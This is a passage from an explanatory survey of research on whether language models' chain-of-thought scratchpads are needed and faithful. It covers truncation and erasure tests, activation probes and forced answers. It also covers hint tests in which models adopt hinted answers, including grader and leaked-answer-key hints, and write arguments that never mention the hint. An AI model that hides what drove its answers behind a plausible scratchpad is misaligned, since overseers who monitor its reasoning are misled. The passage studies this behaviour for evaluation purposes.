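| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
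| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59 | 63 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82 | 84 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88 | 90 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On LogiQA the scratchpad raised accuracy by only one point, yet cutting it short changed the model's answer in about a quarter of cases, averaged over the possible places to cut. Only AQuA had a higher rate. The scratchpad lowered accuracy on HellaSwag and raised it on MMLU, but the model's answers depended on the written text to the same degree on both.

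These results are compatible because a scratchpad can change answers in three ways. Let $g$ be the share of answers that it turns from wrong to right, $l$ the share that it turns from right to wrong, and $w$ the share that it moves from one wrong option to another. Then

$$\text{benefit} = g - l, \qquad \text{share of answers changed} = g + l + w.$$

A small benefit from a scratchpad is no evidence that the model ignored its steps. The scratchpad can change many answers and still have a benefit close to zero if the gains and losses nearly cancel, as they must have on LogiQA. On AQuA, Lanham and colleagues report that the scratchpad changed more than 60% of the answers, but the benefit was 15 points, so changes to at least 45% of the answers produced no net improvement.

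A high dependence score isn't evidence of good reasoning either. A model that gets 42% of a set of questions right probably has no firm answer to many of them, and it may give whatever answer its written steps happen to lead to. Its answers would then depend on the scratchpad without being more accurate because of it.

The scores for mistakes are higher than those for cutting on all eight sets. This may be partly because a model that could answer without any text still follows a false statement when it reads one. Chance probably contributes too. After planting a mistake, Lanham and colleagues had the model write the rest of the scratchpad again with some randomness in its choice of words, which can change the answer even without a planted mistake.

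### Fewer changed answers in abler models

Lanham and colleagues then compared models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. They used a simpler measure, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a scratchpad. On seven of the eight sets, the largest model changed its answer less often than the 13-billion-parameter model. On six sets, the 13-billion model changed its answer more often than any other. Smaller models gained little or nothing from a scratchpad, and Lanham and colleagues suspect that these models could not yet use one.

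Sums gave a cleaner comparison because the researchers could set the difficulty. They asked models to add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits each. On every kind of sum, larger models more often gave the same answer with and without a scratchpad, and models of any given size did so more often on easier sums. Lanham and colleagues concluded that scratchpads are most faithful in models of middling ability for the task, and suggested choosing a weaker model when a trustworthy explanation matters.

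Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* that this measure may capture ability instead. Arithmetic supports their objection. Each question has only one correct answer, so a model that is usually right both with and without a scratchpad can't change its answer often. On ARC Easy, the 2023 model got 96% right with a scratchpad and 96% without one. It must have been right both ways on at least 92% of the questions, so the scratchpad could have changed its answer on at most 8%. The low score on ARC Easy was therefore guaranteed, whether or not the scratchpads described how the model found its answers.

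Bentham and colleagues repeated the comparison on three families of open models and found no such link with ability in the raw figures. A linear fit between accuracy and the share of unchanged answers explained only 2.5% of the variation (R² = 0.025). The weakest models obscured the link because many of them favoured a particular letter. A model that always picks option A gives the same answer with and without a scratchpad, whether or not it can solve the problem.

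To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues asked each question twice without a scratchpad, with the options in a different order the second time, and counted how often the model picked the same letter. They then divided the share of unchanged answers by this figure:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{share of answers unchanged by a scratchpad}}{\text{share of letters unchanged by reordering the options}}$$

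On a test with four options per question, a model that always picks A has 100% in both the numerator and the denominator, so it scores 1. A model that guesses at random repeats its answer a quarter of the time in both, so it also scores 1. A model that knows every answer has 100% in the numerator. When the options are reordered, it picks the right answer's new letter, which matches the old one only a quarter of the time, by chance. The denominator is therefore 25%, and the model scores 4.

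After this correction, accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the score. Bentham and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt that the score measures faithfulness at all. The three cases above suggest they are right. The corrected score runs from 1 for a model that can solve none of the questions to 4 for one that can solve all of them, and its calculation ignores whether the scratchpads are true.

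After the correction, larger Llama 2 models still changed their answers less often than smaller ones, but the trend was nearly flat in the much smaller Pythia models. Answers became more stable at about 1 billion parameters in Pythia and somewhere below 7 billion in Llama 2, so 13 billion was not a general threshold. On sums, the Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters changed its answers most for both two-digit and three-digit numbers, whereas Lanham and colleagues had found that the size with the most changes shifted with difficulty. The comparison included only three sizes of Llama 2, so it could easily have missed a small shift.

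A measure that fails to show whether a scratchpad is faithful can still help show whether the model needed it. If a model gives the same correct answer with and without a scratchpad, it did not need one for that problem. Read this way, the results on sums show that models could do more and more of the addition without writing it out.

### The same questions in eight languages

If models rely less on the steps they write when they already know the answer, a model should rely on those steps more when the same question is asked in a language it knows poorly. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using exam questions in eight languages, from English to Yoruba. The questions covered eight subjects, four that depend mainly on knowledge, such as world religions, and four that depend mainly on reasoning, such as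 formal logic.

The researchers had another model replace one word of the scratchpad with its opposite, then measured how far the probability of the original answer fell. On the knowledge subjects, it fell by a relative 1% or so or more for 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. That threshold is low, but changes in the answers show the same pattern. Among questions that a model had answered in both languages, the replacement changed the answer only in Yoruba 80 times and only in English 9 times. The contrast was much weaker on the reasoning subjects, where the answer changed only in Yoruba 73 times and only in English 40 times.

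Resck and colleagues attribute this to recall. A model that remembers the answer in English can ignore a false word in its scratchpad, but in Yoruba it may have to rely on the scratchpad. It can't recall the result of a calculation in either language, so the scratchpad matters in both. If they are right, the same model can rely on its scratchpad more in one language than in another, even for the same question.

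Bentham and colleagues' objection applies here too, because the models were also less accurate in the languages they knew poorly. When Resck and colleagues looked only at correct answers, the trend on knowledge subjects was half as strong and no longer statistically significant, though it still differed significantly from the trend on reasoning subjects. The evidence is also weaker because the models produced a usable scratchpad and answer for 97% of the questions in English but only 35% in Yoruba, and the missing answers might have shown a different pattern.

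On knowledge subjects, the lower a model's average confidence in a language, the more its answers depended on the scratchpad. Within a single language, however, unsure answers depended on the scratchpad no more than confident ones did. A model's confidence in one answer is therefore a poor guide to whether that answer depended on its scratchpad.

### Erasing and shuffling the steps of reasoning models

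The scratchpads in these studies were short, and most of the questions did not require long calculations. He et al. made similar changes to the much longer scratchpads that reasoning models wrote for MATH-500 and two years of AIME problems. They tested Qwen3-32B and three smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. After each model finished thinking, they edited its scratchpad and forced it to answer immediately.

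Replacing the scratchpad text with filler reduced accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on AIME 2024 and 69 on AIME 2025. On MATH-500, the larger reasoning models solved more problems both with the scratchpad text and without it (up to 33% without), so the loss hardly varied with size. Lanham and colleagues got different results on easier questions, where the largest models already answered almost everything correctly.

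Putting the sentences in random order changed accuracy by at most 0.045 for any model on any of the three sets. A simple explanation is that by the time a model has finished thinking, one of its sentences usually states the answer, and the model only has to find that sentence and copy the number. The order may still have mattered while the model was writing, when each step needed the result of an earlier one, but shuffling the finished text can't test that.

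The results of cutting the text short support this explanation. The last column gives the share of AIME 2024 problems for which the kept part already contains the answer:

| Part of the scratchpad kept | Accuracy of Qwen3-32B | Answer already in the kept part |
|---|---|---|
| First 25% | 0.133 | 0.158 |
| First 50% | 0.333 | 0.383 |
| First 75% | 0.600 | 0.683 |

The model rarely did better than it could have done by copying. Even when given three quarters of the working, it seldom completed the rest without writing it out. In most cases the answer first appeared in the second half of the text, which is evidence against the idea that these scratchpads were added to justify a conclusion reached at the start. The model might still have had the answer internally before writing it, which the table doesn't test. Accuracy is a little lower than the share in the last column, perhaps because AIME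 answers are whole numbers below 1,000 and can appear by chance in the middle of a calculation.

Shuffling the individual tokens was as harmful as erasing everything. Accuracy fell to 0.000 on AIME and 0.333 on MATH-500, although the answer still appeared in 33 to 45% of the shuffled texts. According to He and colleagues, the model would have to put the tokens back in order first, which is too much work for a single pass. That may be true, but shuffling also destroys information. Nothing in the shuffled text marks one number as the answer, so even a reader with unlimited time might not be able to identify it.

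He and colleagues found the same pattern in 19 versions of Qwen3 models after reinforcement learning, including some trained with random rewards. So on competition mathematics, these models' answers relied heavily on their scratchpads. The evidence is strongest for the scratchpad as a whole and for the place where it states the answer, and much weaker for the individual steps that led there.

### Which of the steps mattered?

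*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines what it means for a single step to matter by adapting two definitions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation. Let $q$ be a question, $y$ its correct answer, $A$ the model's answer, and $S = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$ a scratchpad. $\mathrm{do}(S)$ means that the experimenter supplies $S$ instead of letting the model write its own scratchpad.

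Sufficiency concerns a case in which the model used some other scratchpad $\bar S$, or none, and got the question wrong. It is the probability that the model would have been right had $S$ been there:

$$PS = P\bigl(A_{\mathrm{do}(S)} = y \mid A \neq y,\ \bar S,\ q\bigr)$$

Necessity concerns a case in which the model used $S$ and was right. The experimenter keeps everything before step $t$, replaces that step with a different or faulty one, $\bar s_t$, and has the model write new later steps, $s'_{>t}$. Necessity is the probability that the answer then comes out wrong:

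$$PN = P\bigl(A_{\mathrm{do}(s_{<t},\ \bar s_t,\ s'_{>t})} \neq y \mid A = y,\ S,\ q\bigr)$$

The important part of this definition is that the model writes the later steps anew, because this comes closer to what would have happened without the original step. In the scratchpad for 17 × 24, deleting the line 17 × 4 = 68 from the finished text has almost no effect, because the next line, 340 + 68 = 408, still contains both the 68 and the answer. If the model had never written 17 × 4 = 68, it would have had to find the 68 some other way or take another route, such as 17 × 25 − 17.

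Yu and colleagues start from a scratchpad that leads to the right answer. They replace one step, have a model continue from there several times, and have another model judge whether each new version holds up. The step's score is the fraction of versions that fail, so if seven of ten hold up, it scores 0.3. They drop every step that scores below a chosen threshold. This cut the average scratchpad of the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview from 23.9 steps to 3.0 on school-level word problems, and from 108.7 to 76.7 on AIME problems. With DeepSeek-R1, the procedure removed about half of the steps on both, so the results don't show that harder problems generally leave less to cut.

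Accuracy rose as the scratchpads shrank, from 43.3% to 56.7% for QwQ on AIME. But the procedure uses the correct answer to decide which scratchpads to work on, so this gain doesn't show how accurate the model would be unaided. "Necessary" also has a narrower meaning for a step here than "need" has for a whole scratchpad. A step can be unnecessary because the model would have written an equivalent one, or necessary to one line of argument even though the model could have answered without writing any argument.

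Tests that delete steps from a finished text can be misleading in another way. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, examined a common score of this kind. It removes one step at a time, measures how far the probability of the original answer $a$ moves, and takes the average over the $T$ steps of the scratchpad $C$:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\bigl|P(a \mid C) - P(a \mid C \text{ without } s_i)\bigr|$$

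A high value is supposed to indicate a faithful scratchpad. Angdembay and colleagues compared the score with human annotators' judgments of 633 scratchpads from two small open models. In random pairs of one scratchpad the annotators had called faithful and one they had called unfaithful, the faithful one had the higher score only 35% of the time (an AUROC of 0.349), compared with the 50% expected by chance.

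The reversal was concentrated among correct answers. Scratchpads with correct answers had an average score of 0.230 when they were faithful and 0.405 when the annotators considered them rationalisations. Among wrong answers, the score was no better or worse than chance. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model which has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, so removing the step changes little. They think a model that has built an argument towards a given answer can't reconstruct it so easily. On this view, the score measures how much an answer relies on the written steps, and this reliance tends to be low when the model is able to solve the problem.

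The annotators' judgments could be wrong, since they had only the text to go by and could probably see whether the answer was correct. But the score also went in the wrong direction in a second experiment that used no annotators. There, the researchers gave the models a hint and kept the cases where the answer changed to match it. These results come from two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but they are enough to show that low reliance on individual steps shouldn't be treated as proof of a false account, or high reliance as proof of a true one.

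### Texts that the model would not have written

All these tests give the model input unlike the text it learned from. Ordinary writing rarely skips from the middle of an argument to its conclusion, and it almost never includes a page of dots. Lanham et al. suggest that this is why dots lowered accuracy on two of their sets. He et al. object more generally that when an edit lowers accuracy, the model may have needed the original steps, or it may be unable to interpret what replaced them.

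The test can also wrongly count a model as ignoring its scratchpad. A model that reads the scratchpad closely may detect a planted mistake and continue with the right figure, so its answer stays the same. The edit may also fail to introduce a plausible mistake. Lanham and colleagues judged that their second model produced one at least 80% of the time, so up to a fifth of the edits may have tested nothing.

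When different edits give similar results, confusion is a less likely explanation. He and colleagues erased the text in four ways, and the resulting accuracies were within 0.11 of one another, so the oddness of any one replacement can't explain a loss of 0.52 or more. Letting the model write the rest of the scratchpad after an edit also reduces the risk of confusion, because most of what it then reads is its own ordinary prose.

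Erasing a finished scratchpad also differs from never having written one, because the prompts are different. In the direct-answer test for competition problems, ten examples with bare answers come before the problem, so the network can process the problem from the start as one to answer immediately. In an erasing test, the network processes the problem in the usual way, as one to work through at length. The emptied scratchpad and the instruction to answer come after the problem, and later text can't change what the network computed at earlier positions. Nothing carries over from the erased text itself, since the model runs again on only the text that remains.

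Including examples in the prompt can make a large difference, though the effect varies between models. Qwen3.5-397B failed every multiplication until the prompt included them. The accuracy that remains after erasing the steps is therefore a low estimate of what a model can do without them, and the losses of 0.52 to 0.82 on competition mathematics are an upper estimate of how much those models depended on writing them.

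## Does the model have its answer before it finishes writing?

A model may settle on its answer well before the answer appears in the scratchpad. Cutting the text short, as He and colleagues did, can't rule this out. To check, researchers either read the network's internal activations or stop the model part-way and make it answer.

### Three readings of one scratchpad

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did both with two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, and compared the results with what a reader could tell from the text. At many points in each scratchpad, they tried to predict which of four options the model would choose as its answer, correct or not.

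Boppana and colleagues made one prediction of R1's final answer with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations at a single layer. The probe learns how much weight to give each position in the text so far. Averaged over all points in R1's scratchpads, it was right 88.0% of the time on exam questions. A simpler probe that used one position at a time was right only 31.9% of the time, so no single position reliably carries the answer. A copy of the main probe trained on random labels scored 28.2%, about chance. The researchers take this as evidence that the probe detects an answer already in the activations instead of computing one. The control is weak, because no probe could predict random labels on new questions, but a probe this small probably can't solve many exam questions unaided.

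To get a forced answer, they cut the scratchpad at a chosen point, closed the thinking section, began the reply and read off the probability of each answer letter. Lanham and colleagues had done much the same with shorter scratchpads. For the third prediction, another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text so far. It named the option the writer seemed to have settled on, or reported that it couldn't tell. They had instructed it not to solve the question.

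On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start of the scratchpad, well before the text reader could identify the choice. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, all three were much less accurate at first and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call a scratchpad performative when it still reads like deliberation after the model is confident of its final choice. In one case, the probe gave one option a probability above 90% before R1 had written anything about the term "New World Order". R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

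Their performativity rate compares how fast the predictions improve. If $P(x)$ is the accuracy of the probe after a fraction $x$ of the scratchpad and $M(x)$ is that of the text reader, the rate is the average difference between their slopes:

$$\text{rate} = \operatorname{average}_x\,\bigl|P'(x) - M'(x)\bigr|$$

| Model | Questions | Probe against text reader | Forced answer against text reader |
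|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b | MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

If the text reader improves faster throughout, the average equals the probe's lead at the start minus its lead at the end. A rate of 0.417 then means that the text reader closed about 42 percentage points of the probe's lead. A rate near zero means only that the two improved at about the same pace, so the probe could have kept a constant lead. The contrast between easy and hard questions is also much clearer for R1 than for gpt-oss-120b, whose rate on GPQA-Diamond is about half its rate on MMLU-Redux.

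Model size had a similar effect to question difficulty. Boppana and colleagues trained probes on four smaller models derived from R1 and tested them on MMLU-Redux. Average probe accuracy rose from 55.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 73.4% for the 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 88.0% for R1. In the smallest model, probes predicted the final choice with near-chance accuracy at the start of the reasoning and improved mostly in the second half. A small model may need to work out an answer that R1 can recall from memory. The comparison is rough because many probes for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models failed to train properly.

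Stopping the model once the probe is confident can also shorten its output. According to Boppana and colleagues' abstract, this saves up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. Their detailed results for R1 give savings of 68% and 50%, each at 97% of the original performance. The figures presumably differ because they used different confidence thresholds. Because the probe supplies the answer in these tests, they show what R1 and a trained probe can do together, which may be more than R1 could have done alone if stopped at the same point.

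### Does "wait" signal a real change of mind?

Reasoning models often write that they have made a mistake or want to reconsider. If the model's choice of answer never changes while it writes this, the doubt is just a manner of writing. Boppana and colleagues used Gemini to mark such turning points in R1's scratchpads for MMLU-Redux. They then separated out the 215 of 522 scratchpads in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher from start to finish.

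These confident scratchpads had 0.020 turning points per step, and the others had 0.045. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 0.053 and 0.096. The abstract describes turning points as occurring "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts, but that is too strong for a difference of about two to one. Hard questions might also produce more doubt in the text and lower probe confidence, without either causing the other.

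Timing would be better evidence, but the results were inconsistent. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a large shift in the probe's prediction as at other times. This pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond, and gpt-oss-120b sometimes seemed to reconsider before the shift. Individual cases can still be convincing. On a question about Python, the probe predicted the answer for version 2 until around the point where R1 wrote, at step 38, that version 3 treats the expression differently.

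### Asking for an answer after every sentence

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* relies mainly on forced answers. The researchers stopped each model before its first sentence and after every sentence, and made it give an answer each time. They report that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, changed its answer on only 32% of questions and wrote 760 more tokens on average after the last change. These averages combine very different tasks. In the table, smoothing means ignoring a new answer until it has lasted for several sentences.

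| Task for Qwen3-4B | Answer never changed | Never changed, after smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool from a list | 97.7% | 98.8% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 67.0% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 63.0% |
| Mathematics with a numerical answer | 19.4% | 23.5% |

The title describes the choice of a tool very well but describes mathematics badly. Stopping Qwen3-4B before it wrote its first sentence lowered its accuracy by about 60 percentage points on the mathematics problems and 15 on the multiple-choice questions. The prompts contained no examples of direct answers, so the true losses are probably smaller.

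An answer that never changes may be a wrong guess that the model keeps. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the model's answer stayed the same throughout on 39.2% of questions, but only 5.2% of all final answers were right. So the model began with a wrong answer and kept it on at least 34% of the questions. The scratchpad had no effect on those answers, but that does not show that the model could solve the problems without one.

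The 760-token figure also depends on hindsight. The researchers define the settling point as the last change of answer, which can be identified only after the model has finished writing. To see what is achievable in practice, they trained a probe to predict whether the current answer would be the final one. It saved about 500 tokens per question on Qwen3-4B, with a loss of at most about 2 points. The paper's text also gives a loss of only about 4 points on mathematics for a saving of 1,000 tokens, but its tables show losses of 9 to 19 points for savings of that size.

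### The sentence that settles it

The answer could become more likely little by little, or one sentence could decide it. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tested this on three open models with 14 to 26 billion parameters, using mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. They forced an answer after every sentence and measured the model's confidence $p_i$ after sentence $i$. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

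$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

For gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120b, the largest rise in confidence on MATH-500 was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Confidence was mostly near its starting level before the boundary and near its final level after it. The boundary came 13 to 23% of the way through the text for Google's Gemma 4 and 43 to 68% of the way through for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the questions. Under this definition, confidence could still fall later, but Scalena and colleagues report that it never dropped back below the midpoint between its starting and final levels.

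These figures can't measure how often a scratchpad is unnecessary, because Scalena and colleagues discarded every case in which the model was right without one or in which the scratchpad raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. In every remaining case, something the model wrote had made a difference. This selection may also explain why they found that the boundary depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the task, since it removed the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues saw the widest gap between the model's choice and its text.

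A further test altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's scratchpads for AIME 2025. Changing a fifth of the numbers after the boundary left the answer the same in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when a fifth of those before it were changed. When half the numbers were changed, the answer stayed the same in 72% and 27% of runs, respectively.

The two conditions differ in more than where the errors were. When the errors came after the boundary, the model still had all the correct working from before it. When the errors came before the boundary, the researchers removed the rest of the scratchpad, including any later steps that might have caught them. The 72% is also evidence that the model doesn't ignore what follows the boundary, because false numbers there changed more than a quarter of the answers.

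Sentences began with words such as "wait" and "but" about as often after the boundary as before it, so a reader can't use these words to tell whether the answer is already settled.

Scalena and colleagues also trained probes to recognise the boundary as the model wrote. On MATH-500, a cautious version kept 98% of gpt-oss-20b's accuracy and saved 26% of the tokens. On the logic puzzles, the same approach saved only 6%, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. The probe stopped before the boundary in up to 20% of scratchpads outside MATH-500, which probably explains part of that loss. They warn that text after the boundary may have uses that a forced answer doesn't measure, such as adjusting the model's confidence or helping it with later questions.

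### What a probe may be reading

A probe that predicts the final answer may be detecting something other than a decision, such as the word the model is about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested this possibility by giving Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several named candidates and examining its activations just before the model first mentioned a wrong one. A probe trained to predict the name about to appear was right 96.6% of the time. A probe trained to predict the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing.

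On the same puzzles, the final answer could be read from the model only at chance accuracy sixteen tokens before the model wrote it in its conclusion, and with 85.7% accuracy one token before. High accuracy that late may show only that the model is about to write the answer.

This doesn't account for the results on exam questions. When Han and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Qwen3-8B with MMLU questions, the final answer was easier to read than the next option mentioned, and it was readable before the text had referred to any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's option 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so it was following the model's choices rather than the correct answers. The puzzles and the exam questions differed in too many ways for Han and colleagues to say why the results reversed. They conclude that even a probe that reads the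 final answer well doesn't establish when the model commits to it.

Activations can also contain information that the model fails to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes could find the correct answer while the model was writing a wrong one. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether the reasoning will succeed from the activations at the first step. Given one scratchpad that would succeed and one that would fail, the probe scored the successful one higher about 79% of the time, yet the model still wrote the faulty steps. The probe may partly be detecting how hard the question is.

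To show that an early signal influences the outcome, researchers have to change the signal. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Therefore I am. I Think*. A simple probe could predict whether a reasoning model would call a tool, in some cases before the model had written any tokens. When the researchers pushed the activations along the direction the probe had found, the model's behaviour reversed in 7 to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The model then often justified the new choice in its scratchpad. An early probe reading can therefore detect part of what causes decisions like these, which fits the near-total stability of tool choices in Qwen3-4B.

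### A scratchpad of ten steps

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question in ten steps and chooses B, which is correct. An experimenter takes all three readings along the way and gets these invented results:

| Steps written | Forced answer | Probe's prediction | Text reader's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | C | C | can't tell |
| 4 and 5 | C | B | can't tell |
| 6 to 8 | B | B | can't tell |
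| 9 and 10 | B | B | B |

The text reader's verdict shows when the words reveal the model's choice. Someone monitoring this model by reading its scratchpad would learn its choice three steps after the model would have answered B if asked. This delay matters for oversight, but it is irrelevant to whether the model needed to write.

The experimenter can conclude from the forced answers that, in this run, the model would have given the same answer without steps seven to ten. The same doesn't follow for steps one to six, because the model answered C with none of them and first answered B when it had all six. But it may not have needed every one of the six, since the sixth alone might have been enough.

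The probe's prediction at step four is harder to use as evidence. The probe predicts B, the right answer, but the model would have answered C if stopped there, so the probe may be detecting a leaning that the model wouldn't have acted on. The experimenter would have to alter the signal at step four to find out whether it helped cause the model's later answer of B.

The forced answer at step zero is the most useful one for judging whether the model needed a scratchpad. If it had been B, and the model had still chosen that answer when the experimenter reordered the options to rule out luck, the model would not have needed a scratchpad for this question. A forced answer of C is weaker evidence that the model needed one, because a better prompt might have produced B.

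For the same reason, a model's answer may settle late even on a problem it could have solved without writing. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) forced three versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, to give answers as they worked through 77 addition problems. In scratchpads that ended correctly, the versions could often give the right sum before any steps. Accuracy then fell sharply after the first few steps and recovered only near the end. Dalton suggests that half-finished working draws the model towards an intermediate figure, such as the total of one column. In the ten-step example, the answer would be B at step zero, C from steps one to five, and B from step six onwards. Recording only the point where the answer settles would give step six and hide the fact that the model could have answered at once.

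A model that can give the right answer at the start may still give a wrong one later because it relies on a scratchpad it doesn't need. Dalton found ten problems that two of the versions solved directly, but one of them had reached a wrong sum on each when it wrote out its steps. When both versions were given those faulty scratchpads, one repeated the wrong sum on all ten problems and the other on seven.

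Steps seven to ten might also check the answer. A check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, so in a single run it looks the same as padding. Suppose the model writes a hundred such scratchpads, and the last four steps confirm the answer in 95 of them and correct it in five. In those five, the answer settles after step six, so counting the steps after the answer settles leaves out every successful correction. Stopping all hundred runs at step six would leave those five answers wrong.

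## Must a needed scratchpad be truthful, and is an untruthful one unneeded?

If a model can't reach an answer without writing out its working, it is natural to assume that it used the working it wrote. Conversely, when a scratchpad misreports how the model reached its answer, people conclude that the model didn't need to write anything.

### Two questions, one claim

The statements "If a scratchpad is needed, it is faithful" and "If a scratchpad is unfaithful, it is unneeded" are contrapositives, so they are either both true or both false. Each rules out only a scratchpad that is needed but unfaithful, and one clear example of this would refute both.

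| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Needed** | The model has to decode a hint in writing, and the text shows the decoding | The only case that refutes the claim |
| **Unneeded** | The model could answer at once but still writes an accurate account | The model takes its answer from a hint and writes an unrelated argument for it |

The claim that a needed scratchpad must be faithful is easy to confuse with its converse, that a faithful scratchpad must be needed. An accurate scratchpad that the model could have done without refutes the converse but not the original claim. Lanham and colleagues ran experiments that cut scratchpads short, but they didn't treat the results as a direct measure of faithfulness. They point out that reasoning written after the conclusion is settled can still be faithful, and that reasoning that shapes the conclusion can be unfaithful, though in fewer ways.

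To test the claim, an experimenter has to check, on the same model and problem, whether the model fails without a scratchpad and whether its scratchpad is faithful. Most studies of faithfulness look only at the scratchpad.

They also disagree about what counts as unfaithful. A scratchpad can give a false account of how the model reached its answer, or it can leave out something that mattered. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, count both as failures. They also require the steps to be sound, which confuses the quality of the reasoning with the truth of the report, because an accurate record of a bad argument would then count as unfaithful.

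### Answers taken from a hint

Most of the evidence for unfaithful scratchpads comes from hint tests, which Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They tested the older models GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. For one cue, they reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. As Barez and colleagues describe the results, the models often chose that letter on the question they had to answer, and their scratchpads never mentioned the ordering. When the cue pointed to a wrong option, the models wrote detailed arguments for it, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. These results show that the cue changed the answers the models gave after writing a scratchpad, but not what they would have answered without one.

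In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models questions from MMLU and GPQA with six kinds of hint added. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful scratchpads were longer than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain why they left out the hint.

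Young ran a similar test on 12 open models with 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, which all pointed to the same wrong option, say C. In three of them, Young told the model that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C, that the model itself had chosen C in an earlier conversation, or that C came from unauthorised access to the answer key. Two others were a data tag giving C as the answer key and a remark that the automatic grader expected C. For the sixth, Young added no text and moved the wrong option to position A.

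Young counted a hint as influential if the model's answer changed to the hinted option. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the scratchpad acknowledged depending on the hint:

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{influenced answers whose scratchpad acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that the rate was higher because the newer hints were more explicit, the commercial service may have been running an updated R1, and the new judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement. When Young used keyword rules backed by a panel of three other models as the judge instead, the average over all models rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the average for the professor hint rose from 53.9%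 to 97.3%. The rate in a hint test therefore depends on the hint and the judge as well as the model.

Some of the silent cases may not involve any influence from the hint. A model that is unsure of an answer may change it when the prompt changes, and it will sometimes land on the hinted option by luck. If this happened in 3% of runs, it would produce about 180 changes for each kind of hint. That would be about 6% of the 3,232 changes Young counted for the hint about unauthorised access, which had a faithfulness rate of 79.4%, but about 28% of the 650 changes for the hint about an earlier conversation, which had a rate of 35.5%. Chance could therefore explain some of the gap between the two rates, though probably not most of it.

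Young didn't test answers given without a scratchpad, so the test doesn't show whether any of these scratchpads were needed. Dhoot and colleagues tested Olmo 3, a family of open models, both with and without a scratchpad. They took 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and planted a wrong answer in a block of data about each question. In the fully trained model, this hint raised the share of answers that matched it by 7 percentage points with a scratchpad and by 19 points without one. The model therefore didn't need a scratchpad to follow the hint.

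Hints like these produce scratchpads that are unfaithful and unneeded, which is compatible with the claim. But they are unneeded only for the answer the model gave. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem that came with the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote several steps of working, some of it invented, and ended at 4. An analysis of the network's internal computation traced the answer to the hint and found that the written steps had little effect. The model could have copied the 4 without writing any of them. It didn't solve the problem, and it might well have needed a scratchpad to do so.

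### "No" to a question and to its opposite

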